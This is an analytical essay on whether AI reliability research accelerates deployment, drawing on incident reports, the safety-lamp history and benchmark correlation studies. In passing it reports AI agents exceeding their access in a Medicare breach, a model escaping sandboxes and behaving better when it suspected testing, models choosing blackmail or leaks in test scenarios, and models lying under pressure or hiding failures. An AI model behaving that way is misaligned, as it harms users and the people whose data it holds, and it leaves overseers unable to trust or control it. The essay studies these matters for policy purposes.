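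The Medicare breach is harder to classify. The agent exceeded its access while doing a legitimate task. Yan Xiang, a cybersecurity professor at Monash University, said an agent must treat a closed door as a boundary, "not as a puzzle that needs to be solved" (quoted in UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026)). The agent may have failed to recognise the boundary, or recognised it and ignored it. Better training about permissions might prevent a repeat in the first case, but in the second it might work only where the agent expected somebody to be watching.

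People made ordinary mistakes too. Anthropic misconfigured its tests, and OpenAI left a configuration error in its own systems and took about two months to notice the Medicare breach. More dependable containment and monitoring could have prevented some of the harm even if the models had behaved the same way.

These incidents therefore give little reason to think that leaving chatbots and office agents error-prone would produce useful warnings. The models that caused the most alarm were being tested or trained. According to Hawley, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was involved in 95% of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face attack. The attack would still have happened if customers' products had been perfectly accurate.

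Wentworth's worry applies more strongly to break-ins than to ordinary mistakes. A developer can train a model until it stops attempting break-ins in tests, but can't be sure it has stopped elsewhere. The fall in Claude Mythos 5.2's sandbox escapes leaves the same doubt, because the model also suspected more often that it was being tested.

### Objections to preserving faults

Companies often sell faulty systems anyway, so the faults harm people without delaying deployment much. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after high-profile cases that ended in psychosis and suicide, and chatbots kept spreading throughout. Sycophancy did terrible harm to some users, but it did little to slow deployment, and the warning didn't lead quickly to a fix.

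People may also learn to ignore repeated small failures. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that a worsening information environment has made it harder for societies to respond to warnings. Albanese called the Medicare breach minor, and a tenth such breach may get less attention than the first. So far there is little sign of indifference. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", though one poll can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

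Withholding a known fix to preserve a warning is much harder to defend than working on something else. Suppose a researcher discovers a reliable defence against prompt injection and keeps it secret so that thefts keep alarming the public. The victims never agreed to this, no particular theft is likely to change policy, and somebody else might publish the same defence a month later. A researcher who instead spends the year looking for hidden faults hasn't chosen to let anyone be robbed, and this work is closer to what Wentworth recommends.

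Governments can also get warnings without waiting for an accident. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got four leading chatbots to produce plans for terrorist attacks, in one case after getting round an initial refusal. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, responded by planning hearings on AI risks, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Companies can now work on the weaknesses the GAO found.

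Incident reporting could similarly preserve the lesson after a developer has fixed the fault. Better monitoring might have alerted Australia in June instead of September. The Australian committee also wants to stop regulators from using mandatory reports to penalise the companies that file them, so that companies have less reason to hide bad news. But a reported near miss will probably alarm people less than a successful attack. Hawley would probably not have held a hearing if OpenAI's test environment had kept its agents away from Hugging Face.

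## The case that safer deployment is the purpose

Defenders of reliability research argue against leaving faults in place because companies will deploy powerful AI whatever safety researchers do. They say researchers should therefore make each use less harmful and help careful developers compete with careless ones. This is a good argument about everyday harm, but a weaker answer to the charge that the research accelerates deployment. Even if companies would deploy AI anyway, the research could lead them to do it sooner or more widely.

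### What Anthropic says

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need to work on the strongest models, because many of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Anthropic might prefer AI to develop over centuries, but it says people have to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". It expected the computing power behind the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years.

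Anthropic admits that it faces a difficult trade-off. Safety research mustn't speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research even though the method makes money, partly because other developers may invest more in safety if alignment work makes models more valuable.

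Matuschak finds this argument unpersuasive in *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay. He points out that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees all have strong incentives to accelerate, which the essay doesn't discuss. The essay also doesn't explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

Anthropic has since repeated the argument in a text that a forum user, kouteiheika, quoted in December 2025. The company calls its position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. The argument depends heavily on the premise that powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic builds it.

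### Harm per use

Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use. If a fix cuts the average harm per use by a fraction r and multiplies the number of uses by u, it multiplies total harm by u(1 − r). Total harm therefore falls only if u is less than 1/(1 − r).

| Cut in harm per use | Growth in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
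| 99% | 100 times |

The safeguards in Anthropic's first browser pilot cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. If every successful attack did the same damage, use could grow to about 2.1 times its original level before total harm exceeded what it was without the safeguards.

Only the growth in use that the fix causes counts against it. Suppose people use an agent 1,000 times this year and would use it 3,000 times next year without the fix, but 4,000 times with it. If the fix cuts harm per use by 60%, next year's 4,000 uses would do as much harm as 1,600 uses without the fix. That is less than the harm from the 3,000 uses that would have happened otherwise, so the fix reduces total harm even though harm still rises 60% from this year.

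The threshold also holds only if new uses are no more dangerous than old ones. If use doubles and a mistake in each new job does four times the damage, total harm doubles despite the 60% cut. This is a realistic worry because firms that trust an agent more may let it send payments as well as draft emails.

Helping careful developers compete can reduce harm even if their products don't change. Suppose a careful developer's agent does 40% as much harm per use as a careless rival's. Each use that switches from the rival's agent then does 60% less harm, while each entirely new use adds 40% of the harm the rival's agent does per use. Total harm falls if more than 40% of the careful agent's use would otherwise have gone to the rival.

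Evidence may already exist on how many customers would turn to a rival if a careful developer left the market. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June 2026, companies that route requests between AI models could have seen how many users switched to a rival, fell back on an older Claude or stopped. Data from a short outage would be better than guessing, though it wouldn't show what customers would do if the developer left for good.

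A rise in total harm may also be worth accepting if the extra use does enough good. This tradeoff is easier to defend when the people who benefit from an agent also bear its risks than when its mistakes harm strangers.

### The miners' safety lamp

In coal mining, a safety device made more dangerous work possible. Methane, which miners called firedamp, leaked from the coal and exploded when it reached a naked flame. An explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys in 1812. Three years later, Humphry Davy and George Stephenson independently invented lamps designed to burn without igniting the gas.

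In *Safety Underground*, the historian Frank James (2015) says both lamps saved lives but also let owners produce more coal by working deeper seams, which contained more gas. A booklet for miners, reprinted in Northern Mine Research Society's *A Few Words on the Nature and Utility*, said that before the lamp, gas was an almost insurmountable obstacle to working many collieries. A critic quoted in Spartacus Educational's *The Coal Industry* called the lamp "a fatal gift" for the same reason.

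The raw death counts support the critic. *Coal Mines Inspection*, a Victorian history, reports that a parliamentary committee in 1835 counted 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamps and 538 in the 18 years after, a rise of 20%. The committee blamed higher output, larger workings and gassier seams. The mining engineer John Buddle had given Parliament a similar explanation in 1829, adding that miners were now removing pillars of coal they couldn't have worked without the lamp.

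However, these counts are unreliable. The committee admitted that it had failed to get accurate numbers, and many counties sent none. Coroners had also begun holding inquests into mining deaths much more often from about 1814, so recorded deaths might have risen even if actual deaths hadn't.

*The Coal Industry in the 19th Century (Classroom Activity)*, from Spartacus Educational, describes how John Sykes used newspaper reports to count mining deaths in the north-east. He found 323 in 1800–1814 and 587 in 1815–1829, a rise of 82%. But his count had already risen by 90% between 1785–1799 and 1800–1814, before miners had the lamp. He also probably missed many deaths. The Pitt Rivers Museum cites an estimate of 558 deaths in major accidents alone in Northumberland and Durham between 1786 and 1815, whereas Sykes found 493 in accidents of all sizes over almost the same years.

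Coal became safer to produce after 1815, even if total deaths didn't fall. James reports that deaths per million tons of coal in the north-east rose steeply until 1815, fell about as steeply afterwards and then declined gradually, except in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95. The lamp wasn't the only cause, because ventilation also improved. In 1813 Buddle thought about 7,000 cubic feet of air a minute was enough for a mine, but by 1829 he considered 18,000 necessary in one of his collieries.

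The early lamps also worked less well in mines than their inventors had hoped. Murray and Silvestre's *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* reports that they suited still air and went out in the draughts from mechanical ventilators. A miner whose lamp went out had to walk up to three miles to a lamp shop or risk relighting it near gas. Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp* notes that a Royal Commission of 1879–86 was still warning about older lamps of both types, which many mines continued to use.

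French mines later came close to the break-even point in the harm calculation, where growth in output cancels the gain in safety. Between 1885 and 1903, deaths per tonne fell by about 45%, but output rose from 18 million to 33 million tonnes, so yearly deaths hardly changed. But the number of miners rose by about two thirds, so each was considerably safer. Murray and Silvestre credit better lamps and ventilation for much of the improvement across Europe, alongside regulation.

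Comparing mines that used safety lamps with mines that didn't would be even more misleading than comparing years. According to figures in Hansard (1929), explosions between 1927 and December 1929 killed 110 people in British pits with safety lamps and 26 in pits with naked lights. The minister warned against concluding that naked lights were safer, because the rules allowed them only where the risk of explosion was very remote. Similarly, a more dependable AI agent could have a worse accident record than a less dependable one because firms trust it with riskier work.

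The comparison with AI fails in other ways. Attackers keep looking for new ways round an AI model's defences, whereas gas doesn't adapt to a lamp's gauze. Mine explosions were terrible but local, so engineers had a century of accidents to learn from as they improved their equipment. Selling more coal also didn't fund a new kind of mine that could kill people everywhere at once, whereas selling more AI may fund models that could.

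### Adding the risk of catastrophe

Some people fear that stronger AI systems could cause a disaster of that kind, so the calculation needs a second term:

change in expected deaths = H × [u(1 − r) − 1] + (a − s) × L

Here *H* is the number of people everyday failures would kill without the fix, and *L* is the number a catastrophe would kill. The probability of catastrophe rises by *a* because stronger systems arrive sooner, and falls by *s* because the research also makes those systems safer.

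Suppose everyday failures would kill 1,000 people, and a fix cuts harm per use by 60% but increases use by half. Everyday failures would then kill 600 people, so the fix would prevent 400 of those deaths. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, whether the fix saves lives overall depends on a − s, the net change in the chance of catastrophe.

| Net added chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths added | Overall effect of the fix |
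|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Saves 400 lives |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | Saves 320 lives |
| 1 in 20 million | 400 | Breaks even |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | Costs 7,600 lives |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | Costs 79,600 lives |

A probability far too small to measure can therefore reverse the conclusion. Anyone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously can defend reliability research only by arguing that it reduces that risk by more than the lost time increases it. Pointing to the everyday harm it prevents isn't enough. The same arithmetic favours the research if s is larger than a, even by one in a million. A reader could also decline to base any conclusion on such speculative numbers, which would leave only the everyday calculation.

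Anthropic describes three possible scenarios that imply very different values for this second term. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment, so speed adds little risk of catastrophe and alignment work brings the benefits of AI sooner. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it, so both a and s matter. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so research that makes today's products more reliable does almost nothing to make later systems safer, and developing those systems sooner is harmful.

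Anthropic warns that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It says developers should act as though they might be in the pessimistic one unless they have enough evidence against it. By that standard, the good behaviour of current products is weak evidence that speeding up is safe.

### Three versions of inevitability

The statement that AI is coming regardless can mean three things, and only two of them answer the charge of acceleration.

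| Without the research, deployment would still happen | What follows if this is true |
|---|---|
| Eventually | The research may still bring stronger systems forward and increase use, so the charge stands |
| On the same date | The research doesn't bring stronger systems forward, but greater use could still increase everyday harm |
| On the same scale | Use doesn't grow because of the research, so everyday harm falls and there are no extra sales to pay for training |

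Anthropic's essay mainly supports the weakest version. Its evidence is that larger models have kept improving and that spending on them can still grow a lot. Anthropic considers rapid progress more likely than not, but accepts that it might slow or halt. The forecast also includes Anthropic's own future actions, so it can't show that Anthropic's choices make no difference.

Anthropic has also acted as if timing matters. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. That delay would have achieved much less if one company's releases couldn't affect the pace of AI. Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to pace AI development likewise makes sense only if the timing of that development can change.

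For small projects, though, the claim about the same date is nearly true. By the earlier revenue calculation, a fix that increases sales by 5% brings training spending forward by only a week or two. The claim is harder to defend for a method as commercially important as RLHF, which is why Christiano's defence of his work relied partly on the argument that others would have developed it anyway.

The claim that deployment would have continued at the same scale without any safety work is the hardest to reconcile with what companies say about their products. Anthropic says its safeguards made it possible to offer Claude Fable 5 to everyone, so it can't also maintain that the public would have used that model just as much without them. A rival could have filled the gap, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than three months later. But OpenAI's own rules required safeguards for that model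 too, so its release is poor evidence for the claim.

A defender can consistently say that safety wins customers and that total use is fixed, but only if those customers would otherwise have used another company's AI. Nuro's engineers don't fit this account well, because they already used Claude Code and let it do more work unsupervised once an automatic check was available.

### Soares's argument about time

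Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, objects to a common excuse for speeding up AI, that the work advances alignment more than capabilities. He argues in *A note about differential technological development* that researchers who count units of progress this way overlook how long some research takes. They are appealing to differential technological development, which Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, defines as holding back dangerous technologies while accelerating those that improve safety.

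He illustrates this with an invented example in which aligning AGI requires 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of these, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 are four problems that each take 25 years of sequential work. Four people could work on these at the same time, but adding more people wouldn't speed up any of them.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve the four long problems. Bringing AGI forward by two years leaves them unsolved, even if the acceleration somehow gets all 900 years of shared work done. Extra alignment progress can't make up for the lost time if it is progress on the shared work rather than the long problems.

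Soares thinks research that closely observes how current systems behave is usually easy to divide among researchers, while work on basic concepts often has to be done in sequence. He compares the conceptual work to developing general relativity, and suggests that a field may need a new generation of researchers to escape the bad assumptions of the last. By this reasoning, most reliability research speeds up the part of alignment that is least short of time. He doesn't oppose alignment research in general, and he looks more favourably on some theoretical work even when it might advance capabilities.

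The example makes acceleration seem more decisive than it usually would be. Losing two years is fatal if AGI is 26 years away, but it makes no difference if AGI is 40 years away, or if it is ten years away and the long problems would remain unsolved anyway. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The chance of having at least 25 years is then 62.5%. Losing two years lowers that chance to 57.5%, and losing one week lowers it by about 1 in 2,000. Even the one-week reduction is thousands of times the break-even probability in the earlier table, so Soares's conclusion follows easily if alignment really has such long sequential problems.

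Several readers questioned Soares's argument. One thought a rough "craft" of alignment might be good enough for AI at around human level, which could then help to align stronger systems. Another noted that his examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can divide up work and progress much faster, as they do in wartime. One reply was that nobody yet understands alignment well enough to treat it as an engineering problem, but that large numbers of engineers could help if researchers found the right framework.

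Another commenter asked Soares for numbers and guessed that doubling the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence would be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. If that period were four years, cutting it by a day would lose between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 100,000 of that value. Even by this sceptic's guess, a single lost day would matter more than the 400 lives in the earlier example, if losing a share of the future is as bad as the same chance of catastrophe. But the commenter's point was that other effects of research, such as changing the attitudes of people who build AI, may be larger.

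If building AGI has slow steps of its own, research that speeds up only the work that can be divided among people may not bring AGI forward much. Building chip factories and power stations is one such slow step, though it probably takes years rather than decades.

Anthropic's case for studying the strongest models suggests a further reply. If important alignment research can't begin until a sufficiently capable model exists, that research must happen in the time between that model and a dangerous one. If the useful model arrives in year 4 and the dangerous one in year 10, bringing both forward by a year still leaves six years for the research. However, revenue from a more reliable product mostly pays for machines that start running a year or more later, so it is likely to bring later models forward by more than earlier ones. That would shorten the time available for the research.

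## Telling risk reduction from added usefulness

Of two reliability projects on the same topic, one may mostly reduce risk while the other mostly makes a product easier to sell. A funder therefore needs more than arguments about reliability research as a whole to decide whether to pay for a particular project. Four questions help to tell the two kinds of project apart.

1. *Who bears the failure?* If an agent books the wrong flight, the paying user suffers and the developer may lose a customer. A developer has much less reason to act when the failure harms third parties, or everyone.
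2. *Can the user see it?* Customers complain about invented court cases. They can't complain about a mistake that an agent has successfully hidden from them.
3. *Would scale or the market fix it soon?* If larger models or ordinary product work would solve the problem in a year, the research gains at most a year of safer use.
4. *Does it still matter in a system more capable than its overseers?* Arithmetic errors fade as models improve. A system that conceals its aims becomes more dangerous as people lose the ability to check its work.

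As Nielsen argues, markets tend to fix failures that hurt customers quickly and visibly, so asking who a failure harms and who can see it helps predict which failures companies will fix unprompted. The question about scale is partly statistical.

### Testing whether safety tracks capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

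1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.
2. They found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
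3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on capability and 2, 1, 4 and 3 on safety. Each is one place out, so the correlation is 1 − 24/60, or 60%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones −100%. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

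| Benchmark (higher scores mean safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
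| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer could have improved its scores on the first four benchmarks in the table by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and knew more about weapons.

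How closely calibration correlated with accuracy depended on the formula used to measure it. The Brier score, one of the metrics that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a pure measure of calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score penalizes inaccuracy as well as poor calibration. In the simple case where each answer is right or wrong, a model that always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that always claims certainty and is right 95% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better (lower) score of 0.05. Comparing models by Brier score therefore mostly shows which is more accurate.

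These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Newer models, trained differently, could have changed any of them.

### Newer tests

Desai, Truong and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, with 53 models on 56 benchmarks (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026). Model rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other benchmarks for the same safety topic. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tended to do worse.

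In one widely used bias benchmark, for example, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly, and the benchmark's accuracy score can't distinguish prejudice from bad reasoning.

Refusal was an exception, since capability did little to explain how often models refused either dangerous or harmless requests. Models that refused dangerous requests more often tended to refuse harmless ones more often too. The results also depended on the scoring method, as benchmarks that use another model as the judge tended to agree with one another even when they were supposed to measure different things.

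A single "safety score" also hides differences between abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and finds three separate abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variation, and three explained 77%.

The evidence is less settled for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared general knowledge with behaviour in about 20 models. More knowledgeable models tended to complete more customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they also tended to choose blackmail or leaks more often in fictional scenarios (−0.44 with safe behaviour). Knowledge had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks (0.08). When the researchers roughly doubled the number of models, the correlation with safe behaviour in the fictional scenarios weakened to −0.16, and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose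 to 0.34.

They also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks in their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A funder should therefore be wary of any claim about safety and capability that is based on only a few models.

Some measures of safety include competence. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning for robots. The share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while a measure of how often models tried to plan safely ranged only from 37.6% to 56.9%. Suppose a small model produces a workable plan 5% of the time and tries to be safe 40% of the time, and for a large model the figures are 95% and 55%. If the two are independent, the share of plans that are both workable and safe rises from 2% to 52%, and most of that increase comes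 from greater competence rather than from trying to be safe more often.

More capable agents can also do more harm. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed for lack of ability about half as often as DeepSeek-V3 but had a higher rate of harmful actions (79.6% against 72.4%). The older model avoided some harm by failing at the task. *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, finds that more capable models are generally safer in long computer tasks, though it leaves out runs where the agent failed to carry out the task.

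The most recent result, from *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), concerns human rights problems. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but lowered the score for avoiding harm by 0.09. Together, the newer studies make it seem unlikely that scale will fix safety problems in general, but it may still fix particular ones.

### What a correlation can't show

A property that tracks capability can still be worth improving. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice today, its users gain from a fix now even if next year's model would make the mistake less often. The correlation with capability also comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show what a particular project would do. Accuracy and wrong answers usually move together, but they didn't between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

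A safety property can have commercial value even if it doesn't correlate with capability. Jailbreak resistance correlated negatively with capability in 2024, yet Anthropic credits its safeguards with making the general release of Claude Fable 5 possible. Automatic approval in Claude Code likewise stops dangerous commands and lets agents work longer without supervision. The test in *Safetywashing* compares safety with capability, not with revenue or how much access buyers grant.

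In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommend that researchers measure how much their method improves the safety goal, then measure its effect on general capabilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. They call any increase in those capabilities a "capabilities externality". They want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities and, to be especially careful, to leave capabilities almost unchanged.

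Their advice on truthfulness also applies to reliability research. Making a model more truthful can mean improving its accuracy, calibration or honesty. Improving accuracy clearly advances general capabilities, so they suggest that safety researchers focus on calibration and honesty.

They also answer the objection that researchers must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. They say that many neglected problems can be studied without doing so, and that safety researchers can use the capabilities everyone else is already building. This reply is weaker if the neglected problems are less important than the ones that need stronger models.

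A larger gap in the advice is that a method can speed up deployment without changing capabilities. Suppose researchers train a coding agent to admit its mistakes, and the share of failures it conceals falls from 10% to 2% while its coding scores stay the same. The project passes both of Hendrycks and Mazeika's measurements. But firms may stop reviewing the agent's work sooner, because failures do less damage when the agent admits them. Researchers could also measure this effect by randomly assigning firms one version or the other and recording what each firm lets the agent do without approval.

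### Separating honesty from accuracy

Hendrycks and Mazeika later worked on a benchmark that separates two parts of truthfulness, honesty and accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. A model can be honest but wrong, and it can also have the right figure but give a false one to please its user.

MASK has about 1,500 examples written to pressure models to lie. Each is built around a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test first puts the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement for a politician. To establish what the model "believes", the test also includes three neutral questions about the same fact, with two further checks for yes-or-no facts. Another model extracts the answers, and a program compares them.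 A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers, and the neutral answers count as inaccurate if they contradict the truth.

According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the examples cover six kinds of pressure, including pressure to stand by an earlier falsehood, to invent statistics and to continue a draft that already contains false claims.

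Of 30 models, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. In most of the cases that were neither honest nor lies, the model evaded the question, refused to answer or had no consistent belief. Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, with correlations of 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty.

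The negative correlation may exaggerate the problem. Smaller models gave inconsistent neutral answers more often, and a model with no consistent belief can't count as lying, so some of them may have scored better on honesty because they were inconsistent. A model that evaded every question would score perfectly. But the benchmark's verdicts aren't arbitrary, since GPT-4o's answers matched them 83.6% of the time when the researchers later asked it whether it had lied.

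Two simple fixes raised the honesty scores of two small Llama models by 6.6% to 13.1%, but neither came close to eliminating lies. One added an instruction to be honest, and the other trained a model's internal activity to resemble its activity when told to be honest.

The published scores are for models from early 2025, which are now several generations old. Anthropic's admission that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models suggests that greater capability still doesn't guarantee honesty. The Center for AI Safety, where much of the work on both *Safetywashing* and MASK took place, now ranks leading models on risk separately from capability. The risk ranking averages six tests of dangerous behaviour (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). Because the same small group has promoted this way of thinking since 2022, the independent tests by Desai and Wang are valuable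 confirmation that safety and capability can vary separately.

### Six kinds of research

The answers below are judgements about typical projects, and a particular project may differ.

| Research aim | Who bears the failure? | Can the user see it? | Would scale or the market fix it soon? | Does it matter in systems beyond human oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hallucinations | Mostly the user | Often, after checking | Largely | Less, as models know more |
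| Calibration | Mostly the user | Only over many answers | Partly | Yes, if people rely on its stated confidence |
| Resistance to prompt injection | The user and people whose data the agent holds | Usually only after a loss | Partly, since buyers want it but attackers adapt | Yes, but it doesn't change the system's own aims |
| Refusal of weapons requests | Potentially everyone | Yes, but a malicious user welcomes it | No, greater capability makes it worse | Yes, while people can direct the system |
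| Honesty about its own conduct | The user, and potentially everyone | Rarely | Probably only in part | Yes, very much |
| Detection of hidden aims | Potentially everyone | No | Probably not | Yes, most of all |

Work on hallucinations has the weakest case for being counted as safety research that wouldn't otherwise happen. Customers dislike false answers, accuracy rises with scale, and commercial benchmarks already rank companies on accuracy and on how often their models give false answers. But a project that finds a way to tell from a model's internal activity whether it believes its own answer could also help catch lies, which would move the project towards the bottom of the table.

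Prompt injection is harder to judge. Companies are willing to pay for resistance to it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have teams working on the problem. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict. Waiting for larger models would therefore be a poor substitute for research on resistance, though companies might do that research anyway for commercial reasons.

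Refusing weapons requests protects people who have no say in the transaction. A user who wants a pathogen won't object if the model helps. Release rules can still make refusal commercially valuable, as they did for Fable 5.

Companies' commercial incentive to make a model honest depends on whom it deceives. An agent that hides failures from its owner costs the owner money, so companies have a reason to pay for a fix. They have less reason to stop a model from lying on a customer's behalf, as in many of MASK's examples, because the people it misleads aren't the ones paying.

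*Safetywashing* left methods for detecting hidden aims out of its test because the field had no well-established benchmarks for them. These methods seem the clearest case of risk reduction, but they could also have the largest commercial effect of any in the table. If Aschenbrenner is right that doubts about alignment will block deployment, a convincing test for hidden aims would remove much of that obstacle. The four questions identify research that matters for catastrophic risk and that companies would neglect, but not research that slows AI down or leaves its pace unchanged. For the most important problems, there may be no such research.

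### The negative alignment tax

Some people think safety researchers should look for methods that companies want. People usually assume that safety requires some sacrifice. LessWrong's *alignment tax* defines the tax as the extra money, development time or computing power that developers spend, or the performance they lose, to ensure that a system is aligned. The tax ranges from zero, where developers lose nothing by aligning a system, to a maximum where an aligned system would be useless.

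*The case for a negative alignment tax* proposes a method that makes a system more capable by making it more aligned. Its main example is RLHF, which made models both less toxic and more useful. Every leading developer adopted it, probably because competition left them little choice. The post also cites a 2022 Anthropic paper in which alignment training improved large models but reduced the capabilities of those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

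The argument for seeking such methods is that companies have an incentive to use them. If companies are going to build ever more powerful AI anyway, competition may lead them to drop a method that reduces performance, whereas a method that improves the product needs no law or promise to enforce it. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* makes the same argument in terms of profit. It calls an investment a tax if it helps alignment but reduces a company's profits over the next 3 to 12 months, and it argues that researchers can change what companies do by finding and publicising alignment methods that raise profits instead.

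Supporters hope for more than RLHF. Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, suggests building agents whose goals include the goals of others. He suspects this would also give them social skills that customers value. The idea is speculative, and nobody has shown that it would keep a very capable system safe.

This attitude seems common among alignment researchers. The same post describes a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to advancing capabilities than those colleagues actually were. However, people who already do such research have an obvious reason to think it acceptable.

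Critics say the name obscures a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. One commenter on the post argued that raters in RLHF reward both, and that rewarding only helpfulness would probably make the model more capable still, so the harmlessness part does carry a positive tax. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found that tests of whether people prefer a model's answers correlated with capability almost as closely as capability benchmarks correlated with one another, or more so. This makes it hard to count success on those tests as a separate gain in safety.

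Another commenter pointed out that money spent on alignment could be spent on other things. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on an alignment method that improves its product by 3%, or on ordinary research that improves it by 5%. Choosing the alignment method would improve the product but mean giving up two percentage points of further improvement. The post's reply was that some alignment methods might be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities, in which case the developer would choose them anyway.

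The third and most serious objection is that alignment work can make today's AI more useful on average while a safe superhuman system remains harder to build than a dangerous one. Companies would then adopt the profitable methods, gain capability from them, and still face the original alignment tax when it mattered most. The post replied that a method able to move developers towards safe advanced AI would be worth having. That is true, but it assumes the method works on superhuman systems, which profits from today's products can't establish.

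Even a method that works may not need a safety funder. Its supporters have to explain why the companies that would profit from it haven't found it yet.
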